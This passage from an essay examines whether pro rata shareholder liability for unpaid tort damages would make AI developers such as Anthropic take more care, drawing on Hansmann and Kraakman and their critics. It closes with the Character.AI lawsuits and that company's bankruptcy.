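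A change in the law could help distinguish these explanations. If a legislature unexpectedly made shareholders liable for a developer's unpaid damages, investors who thought such damages impossible would have little reason to sell, while those who believed in the risk but relied on limited liability would pay less for the shares. The test would work best if the law applied to some developers but not to similar ones, because a general fall in AI shares could have many other causes.

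## How pro rata shareholder liability would work

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991 to divide a company's unpaid injury claims among its shareholders in proportion to their shares. If damages are D and the company can pay A, someone who holds s of the company's N shares would owe

(s/N) × (D − A).

Under pro rata liability, a shareholder with 1 per cent of the company owes 1 per cent of any damages the company cannot pay, and owes no more if the other shareholders cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole shortfall from any one shareholder, who must then try to recover the other shareholders' portions.

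In Hansmann and Kraakman's example, a rich investor owns 5 per cent of a hotel company, and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. A fire leaves $200 million of damages unpaid. Under the pro rata rule, the investor owes $10 million, and the victims will probably never receive most of the other $190 million. Under joint and several liability, the investor could owe all $200 million, so rich investors have a strong reason to make a company buy insurance before they invest in it. Hansmann and Kraakman find it hard to choose between the two rules for companies with only a few owners. They prefer pro rata liability overall because they want a single rule for all companies, and it works much better for those with publicly traded shares.

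The charge would cover only tort claims, so lenders and suppliers still could not collect from shareholders. But in a bankruptcy, these creditors would normally be paid before accident victims, whereas unsecured creditors now share the company's money with the victims. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that lenders can judge a company's assets more easily than its accident risks, and that victims could collect whatever the company could not pay from its shareholders. A lender could agree to be paid after victims in return for a higher interest rate.

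This change could leave victims worse off if shareholders paid very little. In the earlier example, Anthropic has $230 billion and owes $500 billion to its victims and $100 billion to its suppliers. Under current rules, the victims would receive about $192 billion. Under the proposal, the suppliers would take their $100 billion first, leaving the victims with $130 billion and a $370 billion claim against shareholders. The victims would do better than under current rules only if they collected more than about a sixth of that claim.

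### Easterbrook and Fischel's defence of limited liability

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) lists six benefits of limited liability. Three arise because shareholders do not need to care how rich the other shareholders are. Under joint and several liability, a rich shareholder's likely bill would grow whenever another rich shareholder sold out to a poor one, so shareholders would have to keep checking each other's wealth. A share would also be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so investors would have no single market price to rely on. Takeovers, which give managers a reason to run a company well, would become more expensive because the bidder is usually richer than the people selling.

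Pro rata liability avoids most of these problems because each share carries the same charge, no matter who owns the other shares. But a shareholder who would be bankrupted by the charge would pay only part of it, so a share is worth slightly more to that person. Hansmann and Kraakman think this would hardly affect prices, because few shareholders in a large company would go bankrupt.

Another of the six benefits is diversification. Under joint and several liability, each extra holding would add to an investor's chance of ruin. If every company had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that left an enormous shortfall, an investor with shares in 20 companies would have about a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything.

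Under the pro rata rule, diversifying still makes investors safer. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that even a catastrophic judgment would cost a listed company's shareholders more than about five times the value of their shares. At that limit, an investor with $5,000 in each of 20 companies would lose $25,000 if one of them caused a disaster. An investor with $100,000 in that company alone would lose the full investment and owe another $400,000.

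Easterbrook and Fischel also argue that shareholders who might owe more money would watch managers more closely, and that thousands of small investors could waste effort investigating the same company. These shareholders might also press managers to reject risky projects that are worth undertaking. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that closer attention to accident risks is part of the purpose of shareholder liability, and that insurers already sell assessments of those risks, which many investors could share. Investors who hold shares in many companies should still want managers to accept any project whose average gains exceed its average costs, including harm to victims.

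Hansmann and Kraakman concede that large stakes in dangerous companies would become less attractive to risk-averse investors. Fewer people would then buy enough shares to supervise or replace managers. This would have little effect on Anthropic, because its founders' votes already prevent outsiders from taking control.

Easterbrook and Fischel themselves call the risk that companies impose on accident victims "a real cost of limited liability". They expect insurance to reduce this risk. Managers may want the company to buy more insurance than its shareholders need, because managers can't spread their careers across many companies the way investors spread their money. But Easterbrook and Fischel accept that insurance excludes very large losses, which are the ones at issue here.

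They also argue that limited liability must suit large companies because it has lasted. Owners of small companies often guarantee their companies' loans, so shareholders in large companies could do the same if it were worthwhile. This is good evidence about lenders, who can ask for a guarantee, but it doesn't show that limited liability is efficient for accident victims, who never had the chance to ask for one.

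### Which shareholders would pay

Shares can change hands many times between a company's mistake and a court's judgment. Suppose Anna owns 100 shares in an AI developer when it releases a model in March. She sells them to Ben in June. In September criminals use the model to disable hospital computers, and in October the developer's managers realise that victims are almost certain to sue. Ben sells the shares to Carla in November. The first victims sue in December, and Carla sells the shares to Dan before a court awards damages three years later.

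| Who owes the charge | Shareholder in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Holder at the time of the wrong | Anna or Ben | Courts may struggle to date the wrong |
| Holder when victims sue | Carla | Ben can sell after the attack |
| Holder at the judgment | Dan | Everyone has years to sell |
| Holder when managers expect claims | Ben | Courts must establish what managers knew |

Charging whoever held shares at the time of the wrong makes liability hardest to escape. But if a developer released a model in March and it hurt people in September, a court would have to decide in which month the wrong occurred. For a harm like asbestos, which injured people gradually over 10 or 20 years, a court would have to divide the charge among everyone who had owned shares in that period. Former shareholders could also never be sure they were free of liability.

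Charging whoever holds shares when the court enters judgment is easy to administer. But once a huge award looked likely, shareholders would sell or even give their shares to people with no money.

Hansmann and Kraakman choose a compromise, an "information-based" rule. Liability falls on whoever holds the shares at the earliest of three moments: when victims sue, when managers first learn that claims are highly likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take on its liabilities. Managers could announce the date themselves, and they would have a reason to do so quickly, because hardly anyone would buy the shares until it was clear that new buyers would not be liable. If managers waited too long, victims could ask a court to set the date, and the court would choose the earliest plausible one.

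Anna pays nothing under this rule, although she owned the shares when the developer released the model. The rule can still give her a reason to care about safety, but only if Ben knows how dangerous the model is and therefore pays less for her shares.

Fixing the date early creates another difficulty, because the people who own the company during the lawsuit may not be the people who owe the shortfall. Suppose the company has $300 billion, and victims with an even chance of winning $1.8 trillion at trial offer to settle for $300 billion. Ben and the other old shareholders want to settle, because a trial would give them an even chance of owing $1.5 trillion between them. Dan and the other new shareholders prefer a trial, because they would lose everything in a settlement but have an even chance of keeping the $300 billion at trial. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore require managers to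 protect the old shareholders, if necessary by having a separate committee negotiate settlements.

They also expect insurers to sell old shareholders insurance against the final bill. The hotel company MGM bought this kind of insurance after a fire, but the insurance industry could not cover a shortfall of $1.5 trillion.

### A worked case on Anthropic's scale

In a hypothetical disaster that causes $1.8 trillion in damages, Anthropic has $300 billion left for victims after paying its lenders and suppliers, leaving a shortfall of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's closing price of $97.17 on its first day of trading and its market value of about $1.3 trillion imply about 13.4 billion shares. If that count is rounded to 13 billion, shareholders would owe about $115 per share.

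Someone who bought 100 shares in November at the offer price of $83 loses the $8,300 they paid and owes about $11,500 more. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns or controls 245 million shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026).

| Shareholder | Value of shares lost, at $83 | Further amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of 100 shares | $8,300 | $11,500 |
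| Engineer with 60,000 shares | $5 million | $6.9 million |
| Dario Amodei | $20 billion | $28 billion |
| Google, with 13.7% | $148 billion | $206 billion |
| Amazon, with 14.7% | $159 billion | $221 billion |

Amazon's bill would be about 9 per cent of its $2.5 trillion market value, so it might be able to pay. If most of Amodei's wealth is in Anthropic, he could not pay his bill. Amazon would not have to cover it for him, so the victims would lose whatever they could not collect from him.

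The $1.5 trillion bill would be about six times what Anthropic has raised. The company had raised $141.1 billion by June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and received about $105 billion more in November.

The effect on a small investor depends greatly on whether the shares were a small part of their savings. If the 100 shares made up 5 per cent of a $166,000 portfolio, the disaster would cost about 12 per cent of the portfolio. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, imagine a widower who has put all his savings into an oil company with $30 billion of net assets. A spill leads to damages of $40 billion, which bankrupt the company. He loses everything under present law, and pro rata liability would make him owe another third of what he had invested.

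### How the share price could warn managers

If this disaster had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, and investors again valued a permanent yearly cost at 20 times its amount, the charge would lower the share price by about $2.30, or just under 3 per cent of $83.

The share price could then fall after a careless decision, long before anyone was hurt. Suppose Anthropic skips a safety test, which raises the yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Under limited liability, the price should fall by about $1.66, because shareholders risk only their $83. Under pro rata liability, it should fall by about $3.97, because they also risk a $115 charge.

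Across 13 billion shares, the news would reduce Anthropic's value by $52 billion instead of $22 billion. The larger figure reflects society's whole loss of about $2.6 trillion, which is the same as shareholders would lose in shares and charges. Society's loss consists of $1.8 trillion of harm to victims and $780 billion of the company's value, not counting the $300 billion the company hands over.

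Amodei's own shares would lose about $970 million when investors learned of the skipped test, compared with the $410 million they would lose today. The charge after a disaster may be far more than a founder can pay, but the fall in the share price would cost him money immediately, even if no disaster ever happened.

But the share price cannot respond to a skipped test that investors know nothing about. Hansmann and Kraakman expect shareholders who might have to pay for accidents to demand more information about the risks, and outside analysts to help supply it. That seems plausible for large funds, but an AI developer may understand a new model's dangers much better than any outsider, and its managers have little reason to publicise them.

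Managers may also ignore the share price. Hansmann and Kraakman say that market pressures, such as performance-linked pay, make most managers care about it. They add that even if managers do not respond, investors will start fewer dangerous companies because those companies' shares will sell for less. The second effect would do little to restrain Anthropic soon, since it already has about $230 billion in cash.

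Managers might instead become too careful, because they fear losing their jobs if the company fails. Hansmann and Kraakman think pro rata liability would add little to this fear, since a manager's job is no more at risk when a bankrupt company's shareholders owe money too. The main exception is settlements. Today, victims owed $10 billion by a company with net assets of $3 billion may settle for $2.5 billion, which lets the company survive. If shareholders had to cover the rest, the victims would have a reason to hold out for more. Hansmann and Kraakman also accept that managers with much of their wealth in company shares might spend too much on safety, and this could apply to AI founders.

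### Convertible notes and different classes of share

The formula applies to shareholders, but some investors gain from a developer's success before they own shares. Holders of convertible notes, for example, have made loans that they can exchange for shares. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic recorded a $72.4 billion charge related to its convertible notes, Asianet Newsable reports. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) explains that the notes had become more valuable because the company's value had risen. The noteholders were therefore gaining from Anthropic's growth much as shareholders were. If a disaster had happened then, they would have owed nothing under a rule that counted only shares, and as lenders they would have ranked ahead of the victims for payment.

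Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, suggest that courts treat convertible notes as shares when investors seem to have used them to avoid liability. If Anthropic had notes convertible into 2 billion shares, counting those shares alongside its 13 billion would lower the charge in the example from $115 to $100 a share. An investor whose note could become 100 shares would owe $10,000. But many start-ups use convertible notes for ordinary fundraising, so a court might find no intention to avoid liability. A legislature could remove this uncertainty by counting every convertible note as the shares it could become.

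Replacing shares with notes does not by itself reduce what victims can collect. If investors exchanged half of Anthropic's shares for notes that did not count as shares, each remaining share would owe about $231 instead of $115. Victims would collect less only if the remaining shareholders could not pay the larger charge. Hansmann and Kraakman would also count some loans as shares, such as large loans from directors who own no shares, when the company must repay those loans only after its other debts. They see no need to charge people who trade options created by outsiders, because whoever owns the shares still owes the charge.

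Ordinary borrowing would no longer protect owners who could pay the charge. If Anthropic had pledged another $100 billion of its assets to a lender, the victims would get $100 billion less from the company, and the shareholders would owe $100 billion more.

The formula is easy to apply to Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares, which carry the same claim on profits as other shares. It is harder to apply to the single Class F share that gives the founders control, because they would owe just $115 on it if the charge depended only on the number of shares. The shares that Anthropic's employees use to vote on a few matters raise a similar difficulty. International Business Times reports that Anthropic would redeem both kinds for nothing when the founders' special voting rights ended, which suggests that their value lies in their votes. A workable law would divide the shortfall according to each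 holder's claim on the company's profits. The founders would still owe money on their ordinary shares, but nothing extra for controlling the company.

### Employees, charities and funds

Pro rata liability would make shares a less attractive form of pay. The engineer in the table could lose $5 million of shares and owe another $6.9 million because of someone else's decision. Staff might demand cash or options instead. Someone with an option to buy shares would owe nothing until they used it, unless a court treated the option as a substitute for a share.

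OpenAI's non-profit foundation holds about a quarter of the business, so if OpenAI caused a $1.5 trillion shortfall, the foundation would owe about $375 billion just as its shares became worthless. Holding charities liable would take money from their other work, but exempting them would leave a quarter of the victims' claim unpaid and encourage founders to put shares into friendly foundations.

Large diversified funds could usually pay the charge. If an index fund had 2 per cent of its money in Anthropic at $83 a share, the fund would lose about 4.8 per cent of its assets to the charge and the lost value of its shares. Someone with $50,000 in the fund would lose about $2,400, not counting any damage the disaster did to the other companies it holds.

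For every $10,000 of assets, a fund with half its money in Anthropic would lose $5,000 of shares and owe about $6,950, but it would have only $5,000 left to pay with. Hansmann and Kraakman would let victims collect the remaining $1,950 from the fund's investors, because otherwise people could avoid liability by holding shares through a fund. They think a well-diversified pension fund need not pass the charge on to its members. A plan that invests mainly in the employer's own shares might have to.

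Funds that let investors withdraw at any time would need an additional rule. If some investors withdrew after the liability date but before the judgment, those who stayed could have to pay the leavers' portions. The fund could prevent this by setting aside money for the charge before paying anyone who left.

### Whether dearer capital is a fair price

Hansmann and Kraakman admit that their rule would make raising money by selling shares more expensive, but they think it would deter investment only in companies whose harm outweighs their benefits. Suppose an AI company costs $100 billion to build and would be worth $130 billion to its owners under limited liability. If the damages it is expected to leave unpaid have a present value of $20 billion, the company would still be worth building under pro rata liability. If the present value is $50 billion, investors would refuse to fund it, and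 society would avoid a net loss of $20 billion.

However, a company's customers and the public may gain much more from AI than the company can charge them. Carney notes that companies create such benefits as well as harms, and that nobody can measure the balance. If the more dangerous AI company also gave the public $40 billion of free benefits, not building it would make society $20 billion poorer. But limited liability is a poor way to reward those benefits, because it gives the largest subsidy to the companies with the largest unpaid damages. A government could instead reward useful research directly.

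Investors may also want a discount larger than the average loss. Easterbrook and Fischel point out that diversification cannot remove a risk to the whole economy. A large AI disaster could reduce the value of investors' other shares just when they had to pay Anthropic's victims, so they might want the share price to fall by more than $2.30 for a 0.1 per cent risk. At least part of this extra discount would compensate investors for bearing a risk that present law leaves with the victims.

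Carney doubts that shareholders can always bear the loss better than victims, especially if each victim loses little and some shareholders owe a great deal. A $1.5 trillion shortfall would cost 300 million victims $5,000 each, which many could afford more easily than the engineer could afford $6.9 million. If the same sum were owed to 300,000 badly injured people, each would be $5 million short, and most diversified shareholders could bear the loss far better than the victims could.

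Higher capital costs would do less to prevent a disaster that nobody could have foreseen. Carney cites the law professor Alan Schwartz's argument that liability often cannot deter such accidents without making companies too cautious about everything else. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that courts should sometimes leave the cost of remote risks with victims or their insurers. They would also let courts reduce damages when a company's owners are individuals with much of their wealth in it. If a court did this for Anthropic's founders, it would reduce the liability of the people who make the safety decisions.

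The cost of changing the law would fall mainly on people who already owned shares. If investors came to expect pro rata liability, Anthropic's share price would fall at once, and later buyers would pay less because of the risk they were taking on. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest applying the rule only to claims that victims file at least two years after its adoption. This delay would give the widower time to move his savings into a diversified fund and companies time to buy more insurance, but existing shareholders would still bear the fall in price.

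## Whether shareholders could be made to pay

Pro rata liability would lower the price of a dangerous company's shares only if buyers expected to have to pay. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, accepts for the sake of argument that owners should pay for the harm their companies do, but expects the shares to move to investors from whom nobody could collect.

Suppose a developer's shares would be worth $100 each under limited liability, and the prospect of a charge for unpaid damages makes them worth $10 less to anyone who would have to pay it. An American pension fund would pay at most $90. An investor whose home courts would not enforce the charge would pay up to $100, so the pension fund would sell. If such investors had enough money to buy the whole company, they would bid the price up to nearly $100. The price would then hardly reflect the unpaid damages,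 and managers would have little more reason to prevent a disaster than they have today.

The pension fund could keep its share of the profits. For a fee, the new owner could agree to pay the fund whatever the shares gained, and the fund would pay the new owner whatever they lost. The fund would owe a disaster's victims nothing because it no longer owned the shares. Grundfest expects such trades to give both groups of investors almost the same mix of risk and return as they have under limited liability.

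Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the argument depends on how many shares these out-of-reach investors could hold. If the investors could afford only 30 per cent of the developer, the rest would have to be sold to people who expected to pay the charge and would offer only $90. The out-of-reach investors would also buy at $90 and keep the $10 advantage. Victims would be unable to collect 30 per cent of the money due from shareholders, but the price would still reflect the whole charge.

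This reply is convincing as long as investors who can't be made to pay have little money to invest. Buying half of Anthropic at its first-day value would take about $650 billion, and those investors would have to risk the whole sum on one company. They could buy a small developer much more easily.

### Foreign shareholders

Hansmann and Kraakman consider foreign shareholders the hardest case, because no change in American law can force a foreign court to collect a debt it refuses to recognise. For dangerous industries, they suggest requiring at least 60 per cent of a company's shareholders to be US residents, institutions with substantial American assets, or investors from countries that accept the authority of US courts by treaty. They admit the figure is arbitrary. A company could avoid the rule by buying liability insurance, but Hansmann and Kraakman would require so much coverage that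 almost no company would choose this option.

Anthropic could probably meet the 60 per cent requirement if it is measured by shares held. Amazon, Google and the seven founders together own about 38 per cent, so other acceptable shareholders would need to hold only another 22 per cent. However, founders living in the United States would count towards the 60 per cent even though they could pay only a small part of their bills. A test based on shareholders' wealth would be more useful but much harder to administer. The insurance alternative would not help a frontier developer if insurers can cover only about $20 billion, as Trout estimates.

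In the earlier example of a $1.5 trillion shortfall, a foreign government's investment fund that owned 5 per cent of Anthropic would owe $75 billion. Victims could try to seize any other American shares and buildings it owned, although foreign states have some immunity from American courts. If the fund owned nothing in the United States besides its Anthropic stake, victims would depend on courts in its own country.

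Hansmann and Kraakman also suggest charging the remaining shareholders for what foreign shareholders would not pay. If those foreign shareholders held a quarter of Anthropic's shares, the others would owe about $154 a share instead of $115. The company could compensate the shareholders who owe more with larger dividends. This would protect victims better, but shareholders would have to worry about who owns the other shares, and not having to do so is one of the main attractions of pro rata liability.

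Grundfest also doubted that courts could find foreign owners, some of whom hold shares through countries with strict bank secrecy. Simkovic replies that governments have since gathered much of this ownership information to fight tax evasion, money laundering and terrorism. But a country that reports a shareholder's name to the US tax authorities may still refuse to collect damages from that shareholder. Pistor (2020), in *Limited liability is causing unlimited harm*, expects shareholders to move assets to safe havens and to lobby their own governments to threaten trade sanctions. She thinks these tactics would work less well as more countries adopted similar laws.

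### Funds and special-purpose vehicles

An investment bank could also create a fund that owned shares in one dangerous company and nothing else. In Grundfest's scheme, the fund raises its money by selling debt and options to wealthy investors. After a disaster, the fund owes the charge but has nothing to pay it with, and the investors claim they never owned any shares. Hansmann and Kraakman think no court would accept this, because the fund would have no purpose except to avoid liability. A court could divide the charge among the investors according to how much each had put in. Investors would expect this, so the bank would struggle to sell the scheme.

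The answer is less straightforward for a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to make a single investment. People who invest in private start-ups often pool their money in one, so that the start-up gains only one new shareholder. A court might find no attempt to avoid liability, but under Hansmann and Kraakman's general rule for funds, victims could still collect from the vehicle's investors. If 100 people each put $1 million into a vehicle that bought Anthropic shares at $83, the vehicle would owe about $139 million in the $1.5 trillion example, or $1.39 million for each investor. If some of those investors were themselves vehicles, victims would have to collect from the investors in those vehicles too, perhaps in several countries.

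Venture funds are usually limited partnerships, whose outside partners can lose only what they invest. Hansmann and Kraakman would extend the charge to these partners, since companies could otherwise escape it by becoming limited partnerships. A venture fund with $3 billion of Anthropic shares and $100 million of other investments would owe about $4.2 billion. Without a claim against the partners, the victims could collect at most $100 million. Many of the partners would have plenty of other assets.

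### Debt and rented equipment

Grundfest expects companies to replace much of their share capital with loans and convertible notes. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that even replacing 90 per cent of the shares might save shareholders nothing unless the remaining shares went to people who could not pay. In that case the company would lose the public market for its shares, the noteholders bearing the risk would want control, and a court would probably notice the attempt to avoid liability.

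They compare this with American corporate tax, which lets companies deduct interest but not dividends. Companies could avoid much of the tax by replacing shares with debt, yet they still pay dividends and the government still collects the tax. Grundfest objects that a company can avoid liability without giving up shares, by finding shareholders who are out of reach. The tax comparison does not answer this objection, but it suggests that few large companies would abandon shares merely to save on damages.

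Simkovic thinks the distinction between shares and risky debt is too weak to support the rule, and would also charge lenders and holders of warrants (rights to buy shares). Each investor's bill would depend on the value of their investment and how long they held it while the company was causing harm. Someone who held 10 per cent of the company's total value, including its debt, for a fifth of that period would owe 2 per cent of the shortfall.

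Even this would not cover everyone who finances a company. Simkovic concedes that companies could lease equipment or license technology instead of borrowing to buy it. AI developers already do this extensively for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic's leases with Broadcom, for example, come to about $161 billion. A developer that rents its chips needs less money from shareholders, and the chips' owner would owe nothing under Simkovic's rule unless legislators treated it as an investor.

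### Contractors

A company could also pay someone else to do its most dangerous work. In 1990, according to a newspaper report that Hansmann and Kraakman quote, a Texas oil trader was offering to own refiners' oil at sea until it reached the refinery, and to bear the liability for any spill, for at least 20 cents a barrel. To keep his property away from American courts, he planned to sell everything he had in the United States and move his family to Switzerland.

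Hansmann and Kraakman use the term "high rollers" for people who are rich enough to buy a dangerous business but too poor to pay for its worst accidents, able to run it competently, and willing to risk bankruptcy. They doubt that there are many such people. Lenders would also be reluctant to finance a specialised chemical plant, because they could not easily sell it if the owner failed. Oil tankers and lorries are easier to finance, so Hansmann and Kraakman expect the problem to be worse in transport.

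By this reasoning, a small contractor would struggle to train a frontier model, which takes enormous sums and scarce staff, although renting chips would reduce the capital it needed. Running a finished model would be much easier. A company with few assets could license one, rent servers and sell a risky service, such as automated testing of computer security. If the service caused a disaster, its owners would lose little.

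For oil spills, Hansmann and Kraakman suggest making the companies that produce, own or expect to receive the oil jointly liable with the shipper. Legislators could similarly make a developer liable for what contractors do with its models, so that its shareholders would owe any shortfall. This would remove the developer's reason for hiring a contractor too poor to pay damages, but it would hold the developer liable for misuse it might be unable to prevent.

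### State courts and a federal law

A state that adopted pro rata liability on its own would have legal difficulty enforcing it even against American shareholders. Alexander (1992) argues in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens* that the state's courts would have to apply the law of the company's state of incorporation and would lack authority over shareholders elsewhere. She thinks a federal statute could overcome both problems.

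Hansmann and Kraakman illustrate the disagreement with an invented chemical company. A gas leak at its Illinois plant does $10 billion of harm. The plant belongs to a Delaware subsidiary with $20 million of assets, and the parent has $5 billion. Illinois has adopted pro rata liability, but Delaware protects shareholders. As they read Alexander, Delaware law would apply and the victims could collect only $20 million. Hansmann and Kraakman would instead apply Illinois law, so the parent would pay its $5 billion and its shareholders would owe nearly $5 billion more. An investor with $50,000 of shares would lose them and owe almost another $50,000.

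In support, Hansmann and Kraakman cite two Supreme Court decisions, from 1901 and 1914, that let California hold shareholders of companies incorporated in other states personally liable. In the 1914 case, the charter of an Arizona company said its shareholders were not personally liable. The Court applied California's rule anyway, because the defendant and his associates had planned for the company to do business there. Alexander thinks these cases are different because the shareholders could be understood to have accepted California law. Her distinction seems fair for someone who buys a few shares in a listed developer, but weaker for founders and early backers who help decide where the company operates. Hansmann and Kraakman admit that the law is unsettled.

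A court must also have authority over the person it orders to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Due Process Limits on the Jurisdiction of Courts* explains that the Constitution limits state courts' power over people who live elsewhere. Alexander argues that a small shareholder has no control over what a company does in another state. She cites a case in which the Supreme Court held that Oklahoma could not hear a claim against a New York car dealer whose customer had crashed in Oklahoma. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the dealer no longer owned the car, whereas shareholders still own the company's plant. The company would also defend the case for the shareholders, so they would not have to travel to a distant court. They could dispute little except whether they held the shares on the relevant date.

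Hansmann and Kraakman agree with Alexander that a federal law would be better. Federal courts normally need a connection between the defendant and the state where they sit, but *National Personal Jurisdiction* notes an exception when Congress authorizes nationwide jurisdiction by statute. According to Florey (2026), the Constitution also appears to limit federal power over foreign defendants less than it limits state power. Congress could therefore send all the claims to one court and make that court's judgment binding on every American shareholder, and perhaps on foreign ones.

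Alexander's objections are thus serious for a state acting alone, but a federal law could answer most of them, though it could not make a foreign court enforce the judgment. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that Congress would be hard to persuade.

### Small bills and personal bankruptcy

Even with a federal law, someone would have to collect the money. LoPucki objects that pro rata liability would take thousands of lawsuits. In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman had expected that a court could manage the collection, since bankruptcy trustees already collected debts from hundreds or thousands of a failed company's customers. They would charge the cost of collection to any shareholder who refused to pay or contested the bill and lost. They also suggest selling the smallest debts to collection agencies at a discount.

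After the $1.5 trillion disaster, someone with five Anthropic shares would owe about $575. If it cost $1,000 to pursue them, the victims would lose money by doing so, unless the shareholder had to pay that cost too. The threat of a $1,575 bill should persuade most people to pay the $575. Small bills would be a greater obstacle after smaller disasters. If the shortfall were only $13 billion, the charge would be $1 a share, and even someone with 100 shares would owe $100.

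Victims would lose little if small investors paid nothing. Anthropic's public sale in November covered about 6 per cent of the company, so even if small investors had bought all of it, victims could still pursue the owners of the other 94 per cent.

After a very large disaster, more individuals would be unable to pay. The engineer in the previous section, who loses $5 million of shares and owes another $6.9 million, could go bankrupt to clear whatever debt they could not pay. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep this protection for shareholders because a fresh start gives people a reason to go on working. When they wrote, the law also shielded pension savings from such claims, and most states protected part of the value of a home.

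Shareholders could try to avoid paying by giving property to relatives or putting their shares in a trust for their children. Hansmann and Kraakman think investors in listed companies would rarely bother, because each holding is usually a small part of their wealth. AI founders and employees are an exception. Courts can reverse some gifts made to avoid creditors, especially once a large claim looks likely. A trust that a founder had set up years before anyone saw the danger would be harder to challenge.

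### What partial collection would achieve

Victims would therefore probably collect only part of what shareholders owed. We can estimate how much this would weaken the incentive to take care with the earlier example of a hypothetical developer that has $500 billion of assets and could cause a $5 trillion disaster. The estimate assumes that the developer's owners know what fraction of the $4.5 trillion shortfall they would have to pay, that managers act in the owners' interests, and that spending on care reduces the risk as it did before.

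| Part of shortfall collected | Owners' total loss | Yearly spending on care | Yearly risk | Victims' average unpaid loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 billion | $16.1 billion | 2% | $90 billion |
| 10% | $950 billion | $22.5 billion | 1.05% | $43 billion |
| 50% | $2.75 trillion | $33.1 billion | 0.36% | $8 billion |
| 90% | $4.55 trillion | $38.2 billion | 0.22% | $1 billion |
| All | $5 trillion | $39.1 billion | 0.2% | none |

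Collecting just 10 per cent of the shortfall would nearly halve the risk, because the shortfall is nine times the company's assets and a tenth of it almost doubles what the owners stand to lose. Raising the share collected from 50 to 90 per cent would make much less difference to safety, although it would matter a great deal to the victims if the disaster happened. The gains would be smaller if halving the risk always required doubling the budget. In that case, collecting 10 per cent would cut the risk by about 27 per cent, and collecting half would cut it by about 57 per cent.

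The effect would also be smaller for a company whose owners already had more to lose. In the earlier Anthropic example, skipping a safety test raised the yearly risk of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which lowered the share price by $1.66 under limited liability. The price would fall by $1.89 if shareholders expected to pay 10 per cent of the charge, by $2.81 at 50 per cent, and by $3.74 at 90 per cent.

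For Anthropic, 10 per cent of the shortfall looks like too low an estimate of what victims would collect. Amazon and Google own about 28 per cent of the shares, so victims would collect at least that much if both companies kept their stakes and could pay in full. But 90 per cent looks too high, because the founders own about a tenth of the company and could pay little of their portion. To reach 90 per cent, nearly everyone else would have to pay in full, including employees and foreign investors.

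The share price might still reflect less of the charge than victims could collect. Amazon and Google have business reasons to keep their stakes, even if investors beyond the victims' reach would pay more for them. If those investors set the price, it would fall by little more than $1.66 after Anthropic skipped the test. But Amazon and Google would still have hundreds of billions of dollars of their own at risk, and as major suppliers they could press Anthropic to run the test.

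## Liability for those who control the company

A court can already make a shareholder pay for a company's torts by piercing the corporate veil. According to *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Mendelson, 2002), judges ask whether the company was the owner's "alter ego" or whether the owner used it to commit fraud. An owner who pays household bills from the company's bank account is more likely to be held liable than one who keeps careful books but leaves the account almost empty.

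Courts rarely pierce the corporate veil for thin capital alone. Glynn (2004), in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, explains that many judges are reluctant to take away a protection that legislators granted, and that courts almost never pierce the veil just because a shareholder controls the company. It is hard to predict which cases will succeed. Millon, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, calls veil piercing the most heavily litigated issue in corporate law and its doctrine "notoriously incoherent".

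Owners can also take money out of a company before anyone sues. Mendelson gives the example of a subsidiary that discharges slightly contaminated wastewater and pays its parent regular dividends. A neighbour later discovers that the chemicals have damaged her plant nursery, and the subsidiary cannot pay for all the damage. She would struggle to recover the dividends, because she would have to show that the subsidiary expected a claim like hers when it paid them.

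### An owner's own part in the harm

Victims have a better chance if the owner itself did something wrong. Dow Chemical and Corning each owned half of Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, and their current and former officers and directors filled its board. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995 after women sued over the implants. Courts refused to pierce the veil. But Dow Chemical had tested silicone for toxic effects for decades, and Nevada's supreme court held it directly liable for testing carelessly and failing to use its influence to stop the sales. California's supreme court rejected the same argument.

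Direct liability can therefore give an owner a reason to avoid safety work. If Google carelessly tested one of Anthropic's models and assured Anthropic that the model was safe, victims might have a claim against Google. Their claim would be much weaker if Google had never looked at the model. English courts have also held parent companies directly liable, but Tsang (2022) argues that American courts need not expand direct liability because they can already pierce the veil more broadly than English courts.

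### The Character Technologies lawsuits

Families of children who died or harmed themselves after using Character.AI sued others as well as the company that ran it. In a Colorado case, the defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, Google and its parent Alphabet, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025* (2025). Google had licensed the start-up's technology and rehired both founders.

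In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle several of the lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). These included the Colorado case and others in New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlements did not establish whether Google would have been held liable at trial.

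Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million (Daily Sabah, *AI startup Character.ai files for bankruptcy protection*, 2026). The company blamed high development costs as well as the lawsuits, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits also made the company harder to sell. The National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* (2026) reports that its banker approached 28 possible buyers, who liked the product but were put off by the legal claims.

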